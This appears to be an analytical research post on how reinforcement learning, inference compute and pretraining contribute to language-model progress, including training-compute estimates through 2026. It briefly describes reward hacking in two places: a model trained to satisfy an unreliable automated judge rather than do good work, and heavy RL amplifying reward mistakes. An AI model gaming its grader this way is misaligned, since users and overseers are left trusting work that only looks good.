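Cheng and colleagues propose that RL makes a model favour strategies that worked on many of its training problems. This helps on a new task that needs one of those strategies and hurts on a task that needs a strategy RL has made rarer. Their mathematical model fits the mixed results, but it assumes a fixed list of strategies, which real language models may not have. Fine-tuning on worked examples was usually worse than RL, since it reinforced only the strategies in those examples. Gemma's scores fell on every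 test outside mathematics after this fine-tuning, although the fine-tuned Qwen beat its RL-trained versions on a set of difficult science questions.

Suppliers and developers seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well than others, and demand has shifted toward office work. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, measures how well models do such work. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that experts rated GPT-5.2's output as good as or better than a human professional's on about 71% of tasks. This is strong evidence of ability outside mathematics and code but weak evidence of transfer, because OpenAI was also buying tasks and expert data in many fields.

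Many of these tasks have no single correct answer, so experts write a rubric, a list of criteria that can run to several pages. A person or another model then scores the work against it. When two of Snorkel's reviewers disagree about a score, the company treats the rubric as inconsistent and revises it. Automated judges are cheaper but less reliable. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cites a study in which a language model asked to spot malicious changes to programs was right only 55.4% of the time. If such a judge supplies the score, RL can train a model to satisfy the judge rather than do good work.

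Training models directly on each kind of work may be enough, even if training on one kind continues to help little with others. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, argues that every skill takes hundreds of experts and a huge number of attempts, but that developers can spread this cost over billions of uses. Common tasks are worth the expense because so many people do them. The approach works less well for jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, because nobody can write training tasks for those problems in advance.

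### What more money can fix

Money can buy more tasks. Covering 1,000 kinds of work with 1,000 tasks each, at $2,000 a task, would cost $2 billion. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026 at about $19 billion, so a leading developer could afford this without cutting its compute much. Good checkers are harder to buy. One founder told them that finding experts is fairly easy, but that managing them and checking their work is the main bottleneck. More money pays for more reviewers and repairs, but doubling a company's workforce doesn't immediately double the number of good tasks it produces.

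A developer can also buy parallel experiments and more attempts at each task, but a pass-or-fail score still carries at most one bit. Spending more also does little to change the order in which a run's steps must happen. Faster chips, shorter chains of thought and methods that can learn from attempts by older versions of the model would all reduce the waiting, but they depend on engineering and research results that a developer can't buy on demand.

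Transfer responds least to spending. A developer can pay to train a model on another occupation, but this doesn't guarantee that the training will help with work outside it. If transfer stays weak, post-training can keep improving models at common, checkable work for as long as developers keep buying tasks, while progress on rare, new or very long tasks slows even if compute keeps growing.

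## Whether gains come from training or from longer answers

Reasoning models outperform earlier ones partly because RL has improved their reasoning and partly because they write much longer answers. Developers pay for RL training once, but they pay for longer answers every time someone asks a question. If most of the improvement since 2024 came from longer answers, developers can repeat it only by making each answer more expensive, even if they can still afford more training.

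### The slopes of OpenAI's curves

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with two graphs of its score on AIME, the mathematics competition. One plotted the score against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both used a logarithmic scale for compute, and the points on each lay close to a straight line. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared the slopes:

1. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%. That is 60 points for two orders of magnitude, or 30 points per tenfold increase.
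2. Multiplying RL compute by 100 raised the score from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.
3. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow by 60 ÷ 16.5, or 3.6, orders of magnitude to raise the score from 20% to 80%. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, which makes it four orders, or a 10,000-fold increase.

By this rule, RL compute has to grow by the square of the increase in inference compute to produce the same gain. Ten times as much RL compute helps about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens, and 10,000 times as much helps about as much as 100 times as many tokens.

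A graph from the launch of o3 showed a similar slope for RL. As RL compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. The slope for inference is fairly typical. Ord found nearly the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another set of AIME problems, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. On some other tests, scores rise more slowly or level off below 80%.

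Ord's estimate that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a 100-fold increase in pre-training also relies on two earlier studies, one of them on board games. They estimated that matching 100 times as much training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute, and Ord squares 1,000 to get a million. This step is the weakest part of the calculation, because it applies a ratio from AIME to results from quite different tasks. With the unrounded slopes from the o1 graphs, the estimate falls to about 280,000-fold, which no developer could afford either.

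### How precise the exchange rate is

The first version of the o1 graphs had no numbers on the compute axes. Ord inferred that each axis covered about two orders of magnitude, and a later version with relative numbers confirmed this. Neither version gives compute in FLOP, so the graphs show how much a tenfold increase helps but not how much compute that increase takes.

Small errors in reading the graphs change the result a lot. If the RL curve had risen from 30% to 70% instead of 33% to 66%, the same calculation would give a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000. The unrounded slopes give 4,300 from the o1 graph and 7,400 from the o3 graph.

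Percentage points are also an awkward unit, because a score can't rise above 100%. An alternative is log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, which has no upper limit. On that scale, the o1 graph gives a factor of about 11,000 and the o3 graph about 4,500. So it is fairly safe to say that RL needed much more extra compute than inference did for the same gain on AIME, but the factor of 10,000 could easily be several times too high or too low.

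Some of the gain shown in the RL curve may also come from longer answers, because models often write more as RL proceeds. In one of DeepSeek's runs for R1, the average answer grew roughly linearly from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over about 8,000 training steps.

This growth in answer length might explain why RL's slope is half as steep. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many steps. If each tenfold increase in steps adds a fixed gain, each tenfold increase in compute adds only half that gain. Ord first attributed the shallower slope to the small amount of information in each RL score, but a constant shortage would shift the whole curve to the right without flattening it. Ord has since suggested that longer answers could be part of the explanation. If so,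 a developer that kept answers short during training might get better returns from RL than the exchange rate implies.

### Comparing models at equal answer length

Ord's other evidence comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Ord assumed that Anthropic built it on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users call Claude 3.6. Users can choose how long Claude 3.7 thinks, so Ord could draw a line through its scores at different answer lengths. At Claude 3.6's usual length, the line was slightly above Claude 3.6's score. That difference is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement came from longer answers.

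| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share of gain from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA diamond (difficult science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as Claude 3.6's, so each use cost about 30 times as much. By contrast, Ord estimates that RL added about 1% to the total training cost of the first reasoning models.

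Epoch AI, whose data Ord used, had divided the gain about evenly between training and longer thinking. To measure the effect of training, it compared Claude 3.6 to Claude 3.7 with extended thinking turned off. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.6, and Ord attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to length. Epoch AI also measured gains by the increase in pre-training compute that would have produced them, so its shares and Ord's aren't directly comparable.

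Ord's table shows how much of the gain users have to pay for each time they use the model, but not how much of it RL caused. Suppose a base model scores 40%, and RL raises this to 46% at the same answer length and to 74% with long answers. Without RL, long answers would raise the score only to 42%, because the base model can't use the extra tokens well. RL then accounts for 6 of the 34 points gained if the developer adds it before lengthening the answers, and for 32 if the developer adds it afterward. Both calculations are correct, because most of the gain requires RL and long answers together.

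Ord accepts this, and writes that making longer chains of thought useful may be RL's most important legacy. The argument is that a gain that appears only in long answers is expensive to use, even if the training that made it possible was cheap.

### Whether longer answers were a one-time step

Ord reports two objections to his earlier statements. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that RL makes models much better at the same number of tokens. Josh You of Epoch AI said that the increase in answer length was a one-time step and that further gains would come from more RL. Ord replies that Claude gained only 4–9 points at equal length, and that ten times as much RL between o1 and o3 improved performance only about as much as using three times as many tokens.

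The reply to Hendrycks is good evidence about the first reasoning models but weak evidence about later ones, because it compares only one pair of models, and the newer one came from an early stage of RL. Josh You's objection is about the progress after that stage, so later models test it better. Ord found from OpenAI's graphs of score against answer length that o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of o3's tokens on GPQA diamond and on SWE-bench, a programming test.

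OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 with thinking outperformed o3 in areas including visual reasoning, programming and graduate-level science, while writing 50–80% fewer tokens. That is between a fifth and a half as many tokens as o3, a range that includes Ord's estimate of a third.

This is what Ord's exchange rate predicts for another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI hasn't published how much GPT-5 used. Ord inferred a tenfold increase because it would fit the pattern, so the result can't also be evidence for the pattern. OpenAI may also have shortened the answers with better data or training methods, or by rewarding short solutions.

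Falling token use also supports part of Josh You's objection. If o1 needed answers 30 times as long as an ordinary model's, and two later models each needed a third as many tokens as the one before, the second would match o1's ability with answers only about three times as long as an ordinary model's. The large increase in the cost of an answer would then be temporary for any fixed level of ability.

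Ord is mainly concerned with new levels of ability, though. A developer can use the saving to make existing answers cheaper, or let the model think as long as before and get a higher score. OpenAI did some of both with o3. It reported that it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude, and that o3 outperformed o1 at equal latency and cost. The highest scores still required more inference compute.

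Another problem with the exchange rate is that scores eventually level off as answers get longer, and training can raise the level they reach. If Grok 4 received 10,000 times as much RL as some earlier version of itself, then by Ord's rule the earlier version should be able to match it with 100 times as much inference compute. This seems unlikely on hard problems, because the earlier version would probably stop improving long before then. The rule can hold only where both curves are still rising. Ord has replied that training does make longer answers productive, but that his point is that users still have to pay for them.

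Developers can also use inference compute for many separate attempts instead of one long answer. Yue and colleagues found that base models often catch up with their RL-trained versions in mathematics when given hundreds of attempts. But users need one answer, and without a checker they may not be able to tell which of 256 attempts is correct.

Some tasks benefit from neither long answers nor reasoning training. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks where it could compare models, and OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing with an early version of o1. An exchange rate measured on competition mathematics doesn't apply to these tasks.

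### Long answers as training data

Developers can train later models on long answers, so they don't have to spend the extra compute for long answers every time a model is used. According to Epoch AI, for example, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 partly on the answers of a reasoning model built on its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2.5.

Generating this data can be cheap compared with a large training run, and the developer pays for it once, though millions of people may use the model trained on it.

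This is a strong objection to treating all gains from long answers as a permanent running cost. But training the next model this way saves money only if it learns to solve the same problems in fewer tokens or without a visible chain of thought. If its chains of thought are just as long, users still have to pay for them. GPT-5's shorter answers are consistent with it having learned to use fewer tokens, but OpenAI hasn't said how much it trained GPT-5 on o3's solutions.

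Some model also has to find each solution first. A developer may have paid for the compute for that search during training, but if the task is new, the user pays for it.

### What the two kinds of compute cost

Whether RL or inference compute is the better purchase depends on how much of each a developer already uses, as well as on Ord's exchange rate. Suppose a developer spends *T* a year on final training runs, including a share *s* on RL, and *I* a year on inference. Ten times as much RL adds 9*sT* to its yearly costs, and three times as many tokens per answer adds 2*I*. If both bring the same gain, RL is cheaper when 9*sT* is less than 2*I*.

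OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison. Final runs made up about a tenth of its spending on research compute in 2024, and it split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If both ratios hold for the same year, spending on inference (*I*) is about ten times spending on final runs (*T*), so tripling the length of every answer would add 20*T*. If RL already made up half of *T*, increasing it tenfold would add 4.5*T*, less than a quarter as much.

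The next tenfold increase in RL would add 45*T*, because RL would already use 5*T*. That is more than twice the compute added by tripling answer length. Under these assumptions, a developer should increase RL tenfold once more after it matches pre-training, and then rely on longer answers.

Ord made a similar forecast by judgement in November 2025, expecting that another 10- or 100-fold increase in RL compute might bring "another jump or two in reasoning ability" before cheap growth in RL ended. Ord wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic probably hadn't yet spent as much compute on RL as on pre-training.

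This comparison may overstate the compute needed for longer answers, because a developer can lengthen only some of them. OpenAI built GPT-5 to send easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that thinks for longer. If only a tenth of inference compute goes to questions that benefit from more thinking, tripling the compute for those questions adds 0.2*I* instead of 2*I*. On the other hand, the number of users tends to grow, which raises the compute needed for longer answers but not for training.

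Ord doubts that consumers would pay for very long answers. A $20 monthly subscription costs less than a dollar a day, and Ord guesses that most people would pay at most about $10 a day. That would allow roughly a tenfold increase in tokens per question. After that, answers could get longer only as fast as the price per token falls, which Ord estimates at about threefold a year.

Companies may be willing to pay much more than consumers. If longer thinking lets a model finish a programming project instead of a single function, the result is worth more, and the company might otherwise have to pay a person for several days' work. Ord accepts that much higher prices are plausible in some industries but is sceptical that they would be common. The disagreement is partly about which tasks longer answers make possible. A developer can't charge 100 times as much for a slightly better reply to an ordinary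 question, but perhaps could if the model completed a new kind of work.

### Equal pretraining loss, different capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures that separate the effect of pretraining from everything that comes after it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026, and proposed using them to set shared safety limits. OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own code.

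Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss, also called log-perplexity. The model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the tokens. A loss of 0.904, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.904, or 40.5%.

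Kaplan responded on December 4 with Anthropic's losses and compared both companies' losses with capability scores. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
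| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 was almost no better than GPT-4o at predicting code, with a typical probability of 40.6% compared with 40.5%, but it scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3, with a typical probability of 41.6%, but scored 12 points lower. OpenAI and Anthropic used different test data, so Claude's much lower losses don't mean it predicts text better than OpenAI's models.

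The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's use of the index, says the company added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The public scores show a similar pattern, though. Epoch AI gives o1 142.7 and o3 147.1, a difference of 4.4 points, compared with 6.5 in Anthropic's version. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public setup, so comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable than comparisons between the two companies' models.

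These figures are strong evidence that models improved a great deal after pre-training. They don't show whether the improvement came from training or from longer answers, because Kaplan's comparison didn't hold answer length fixed. OpenAI trained o1 to write long chains of thought, which GPT-4o didn't do, so the 15.5-point gap between them includes both effects that Ord tried to separate. OpenAI also trained o3 to use tools, for example to run code and search the web, which may have added to its score on some tests.

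Claude 3.6 gained 2.9 points over Claude 3.5 before Anthropic introduced extended thinking. Claude 3.7, which had extended thinking, gained another 7.6 points. This fits Ord's view that much of the first large gain came with longer answers. The equal losses also support Ord's assumption that Claude 3.7 shared a base model with Claude 3.6, although two different models could have the same loss.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a broader estimate by comparing open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a range of 35% to 75%. So about half the progress in these models came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to leading closed models, and the estimate also combines the effects of post-training and longer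 answers.

GPT-5 is better evidence that post-training helps even without longer answers. It outperformed o3 while writing 50–80% fewer tokens, so longer answers don't explain the improvement. Better text prediction probably doesn't either, because OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Most of the improvement must have come from post-training in the broad sense, but it could be due to better methods and tasks as much as to more compute.

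OpenAI's loss curve has some weaknesses. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it divides text into tokens, which can affect the average loss per token. This matters for comparing GPT-4 with later models, but it shouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3. The test data are also limited, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

If the curve is accurate, it undermines one premise of Ord's 2025 argument that inference was the only remaining way to get large gains from more compute. Ord reasoned that growth in pre-training had stalled and that RL would soon be too expensive. OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.022 a year until early 2026, which is consistent with a stall, but it has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, according to Cotra and Denain. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that the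 loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At the recent rate, a fall of that size takes about six months.

Anthropic's loss has fallen too, from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, while its capability score rose from 140.5 to 179.4. But a given drop in loss doesn't produce a fixed gain in capability. The rise in OpenAI's ECI scores has sped up much less than the fall in its loss, according to 机器之心's account of the analysis by Cotra and Denain.

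Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms rather than to more compute, so faster progress in pre-training doesn't prove that Ord was wrong about returns to compute. But a better base model can give better answers without writing more tokens, and if it is no larger than the old one, each token costs about the same. Developers can therefore still improve answers without making users pay for longer ones, even if RL compute grows only as fast as the rest of the budget.

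## The size of training runs since GPT-5

Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and that training compute would return to its earlier growth, "though perhaps not for long". GPT-6 very probably did. But the largest known runs have grown much more slowly than the earlier trend, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP.

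### GPT-6 Astra and the forecast

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls it the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's data-center programme. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4e26 FLOP, the most of any model in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI estimated 9e25 to 4e26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, so by these estimates GPT-6 Astra used about 2.4 to 10 times as much.

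These estimates can be far off. When Epoch AI doesn't know enough to count operations, it works from hardware, cost or benchmark scores, Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains. It gives each entry one of three ratings, each with a 90% confidence interval:

| Rating | Margin of error | Range for an estimate of 9.4e26 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× either way | 3e26 to 3e27 |
| Likely | 10× either way | 9e25 to 9e27 |
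| Speculative | 31× either way | 3e25 to 3e28 |

A "confident" rating requires specific technical details from a reliable source. OpenAI has rarely given such details for its recent models, so one of the wider ranges probably applies to GPT-6 Astra. Latent.Space describes the model as "lightly looped", meaning that each token passes through some layers more than once. The 6-operations rule counts each parameter once per token, so it would underestimate the training compute of such a model.

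The forecast about GPT-6 is still likely to be right. Even if GPT-4.5 was at the top of its range, the forecast would be wrong only if GPT-6's true figure were less than half the estimate. OpenAI also had many more chips by then, and its *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which suggests that the company had expanded both pre-training and post-training.

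It is less clear that growth returned to trend. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models had grown about 5× a year (range 4× to 6×) since 2020. The table uses its estimates to compare GPT-6 Astra with some earlier runs.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6e26 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 9e25 to 4e26 (an older estimate was 6.4e25) |
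| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 (speculative) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4e26 |

The largest estimate of training compute grew 22-fold in the 23 months from GPT-4 to Grok 3, or 5× a year. It only doubled in the 18 months from Grok 3 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 1.6× a year. If the 5× trend had continued from Grok 3, the largest run by September 2026 would have used about 5.5e27 FLOP, nearly six times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That estimate could be six times too low if it has one of the wider uncertainty ranges, but there is no particular reason to think it is too low.

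OpenAI's training runs started growing again. Its training compute grew between 1.8× and 4.8× a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, depending on where GPT-4.5's compute fell within its estimated range. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, so the increase from GPT-5 to GPT-6, over thirteen months, was probably larger. But OpenAI hasn't returned to using about 100 times as much compute for each new GPT number. GPT-6 Astra, two numbers after GPT-4, used about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4.

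About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI considers notable, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute estimate in its database. The seven models with the highest estimates are all from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, so Anthropic's models have either lower estimates or none.

### Anthropic's runs under 1e26 FLOP

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP, some of them much less. These include models that advanced what AI could do. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes RL. Most of the year's Claude models therefore used less than about a ninth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

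Some models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of leading models from chips and prices, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 1e26, and probably Opus 5.5 too. McCandlish was also counting releases rather than pre-training runs. Nesov thinks that both Anthropic and OpenAI continue pre-training older models and release the results under new version numbers. If so, several of the models under 1e26 may share one pre-training run.

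Anthropic's statement is better evidence than an outside estimate, because the company knows the real figures. It may have wanted to look efficient, since it had recently filed to sell shares to the public. But the disclosure also works against Anthropic's interests, because it gives competitors information they couldn't easily find and supports stricter regulation of Anthropic's own models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 1e26 FLOP as a threshold for safety duties, and since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 1e25. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient, although it doesn't know its competitors' figures.

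Some outsiders had guessed that Mythos was trained with about 1e27 FLOP. One calculation started from 200,000 H100s, which together perform about 4e20 operations a second in 8-bit format. Running for three months at 40% of peak, they would deliver about 1.3e27 FLOP, or about half as much in 16-bit format. Anthropic could have done a training run of this size with that many chips, but it may have used them for something else. McCandlish's statement doesn't rule out 1e27 FLOP for Mythos, because Mythos may be one of the exceptions.

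The guesses for smaller models were probably too high. Nesov had estimated 3e26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series and responded to the disclosure by working out how the true figure could be a quarter of that. The earlier estimate assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens:

6 × 6.5e11 × 7.8e13 ≈ 3.0e26 FLOP

The new one assumes 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens:

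6 × 4.5e11 × 2.7e13 ≈ 7.3e25 FLOP

Neither the number of parameters nor the ratio of tokens to parameters is public. Compute grows with the square of the number of parameters when the ratio is fixed, so moderate reductions in both are enough to cut the compute estimate to a quarter.

Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to other models. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method systematically overestimates compute for models trained more efficiently, because they score higher than the curve predicts for the compute they used. For this reason, Epoch AI did not use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out after the models used to fit the curve.

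Epoch AI extrapolated from earlier trends that about 30 notable models, starting with Grok 3, would have used more than 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If most of Anthropic's models are below that level, other developers would have to supply nearly all of the 30 for the forecast to hold.

### How smaller runs can keep up

Kaplan attributes the small size of these runs to better algorithms. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan considers a run's total FLOP a much worse guide to a model's abilities than its pretraining loss. It also reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 1e26 FLOP in one run, even if the developer put no limits on the speed of its research.

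A better algorithm can replace compute. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, a 1e26 run with the new method is as good as a 3e26 run with the old one. Nesov estimates that the methods that became available during 2026 gave about this threefold saving. A developer that found such a saving every year could keep its runs at 1e26 and progress as fast as one that kept its old methods and tripled its compute each year.

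But competitors improve their algorithms too. To match GPT-6 Astra with 1e26 FLOP, Anthropic would need methods about nine times as efficient as OpenAI's, a lead of two such threefold improvements. That is possible but would be surprising, since the two companies hire from the same pool of researchers. The Claude models closest to OpenAI's best may instead be the ones that used more than 1e26 FLOP. On Anthropic's own index, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 scored slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Nesov suspects that both used more than 1e26 FLOP.

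A large training run doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer reported that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers thought xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. If they were right, xAI was using extra compute to make up for weaker methods, while Anthropic was using better methods to make up for less compute.

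Distillation may explain another part of the difference, because the compute total for a distilled model normally leaves out the training of the larger model it learned from. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been distilled from Mythos. Opus 4.8's own training could then have used less than 1e26 FLOP, even though Anthropic couldn't have made it without a larger run.

Generating synthetic training text matters less. Even 10 trillion tokens from a model with a trillion active parameters would take 2e25 FLOP, a fifth of a 1e26 run. Leaving that compute out of the total could put a model just below the threshold, but it couldn't explain a ninefold difference from GPT-6 Astra unless the developer generated far more text or discarded most of it.

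### Where the rest of the compute goes

Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown 4× a year despite its small training runs, while OpenAI's grew 3× a year. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was $433 million for the whole of 2023 and almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, compared with about half at OpenAI in 2025.

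A final run of 1e26 FLOP is a small part of such a budget. At 40% of peak speed, it takes about 69 million H100-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. That is about 3% of the more than $4.4 billion Anthropic spent on research compute in those six months. If the whole run were RL at 10% of peak speed, it would cost $560 million, or about an eighth of that spending. Anthropic could therefore have trained several such models and still had most of its research compute left.

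OpenAI's much larger run was also a small part of its budget. At the same prices, 9.4e26 FLOP would cost about $1.3 billion, or 7% of the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026. OpenAI probably paid less, since newer chips deliver more operations per dollar. Chips probably weren't the main constraint either. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center in December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute equals about 45 such runs, which that data center could complete in a little over two months.

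Much of the remaining compute goes to experiments. Josh You told Transformer that companies were using a lot of compute to test which training recipes work best. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has explained that a developer wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it starts a long pre-training run. Kaplan also lists synthetic data and RL among the main uses, and calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Anthropic's more efficient algorithms therefore took a lot of compute to develop, and the company probably kept its final runs small partly by spending billions of dollars on this research.

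In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI systems carry out, and how well people oversee those systems. From July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

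These two percentages don't separate final runs from experiments, so they can't confirm the 3% calculated above. They also cover only eight days. A final run may occupy a large part of a developer's chips for weeks and then end, so the same company could report very different shares a few months apart. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements from inside the company, which would allow tracking over time.

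### Whether progress needs larger runs

Since February 2025, the largest known training run has grown only about 1.6× a year, while the best models have continued to improve at least as fast as before. Larger final runs therefore weren't necessary for rapid progress over this period. The argument for a slowdown assumes that progress depends on growth in training compute, but a shortage of chips or money that limited the size of the largest run might slow progress less than this assumption implies.

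But total research compute was growing much faster, and it depends on the same chips, power and money. We can't tell from the last two years whether algorithms would have improved as quickly without this growth, because OpenAI and Anthropic both kept expanding. If better algorithms require more and more experiments, premise 5 of the argument still matters, but the relevant quantity is total research compute rather than the size of one run.

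McCandlish expects progress to speed up even without much larger runs, because AI systems are taking over more of the research on algorithms. Anthropic's 12% figure suggests that people still directed most uses of its research compute in July 2026. AI-driven research could make better use of research compute, but it would still be limited by it, because its experiments also need chips.

The disclosure also implies a limit on how much Anthropic has spent on RL. Amodei expected companies to spend hundreds of millions and billions of dollars on it. If RL runs at 10% of peak speed, a total below 1e26 FLOP means that Anthropic spent less than about $560 million on RL for most of its 2026 models. It could have spent hundreds of millions, but not billions unless it used its chips much less efficiently.

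### Deliberate delays

Some limits on the size of runs are now voluntary. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and use the time for alignment research and for protecting its model weights from theft. He has also suggested that developers spend some days testing a newly trained frontier model before using it for their own AI research.

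The announcement came too late to explain why runs were small earlier in 2026, and six weeks is a short delay. If Anthropic's compute grows 4× a year, it will grow about 17% during the delay, so the postponed run could be slightly larger. Anthropic can also use the chips for experiments or RL in the meantime.

A permanent limit on pre-training would change more. Kaplan warns that developers would respond by putting much more RL into smaller base models. They might even move ordinary next-token training into the RL stage to avoid the limit. The rule would then raise post-training's share of compute, even if an extra dollar were still better spent on pre-training. Kaplan considers this route more dangerous because heavy RL can amplify any mistake in how the training tasks reward a model, and Anthropic has thousands of RL environments that could contain such mistakes.

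Anthropic still seems to plan larger runs. Nesov expects the delayed run to start in January 2027 and to produce a model bigger than Fable, using perhaps 1.5e27 FLOP. That would be about 60% more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra and at least fifteen times the compute of most Claude models released in 2026. Before the disclosure, Nesov had expected 6e27 FLOP, although that figure assumed 8-bit operations, which chips perform at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

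## How far chips, power and time allow training to grow

Training compute for the largest language models has grown 4.8× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Developers achieved this by using more chips, faster chips and longer training runs, but not all of these increases can continue.

### Where the growth came from

To separate out the effect of run length, Epoch AI calculated how much compute each model's chips could have delivered in one year. That amount grew 3.2× a year. Dividing the 4.8× annual growth in training compute by 3.2 leaves a factor of 1.5 for longer runs, close to the 1.4× annual growth in run length that Epoch AI reports.

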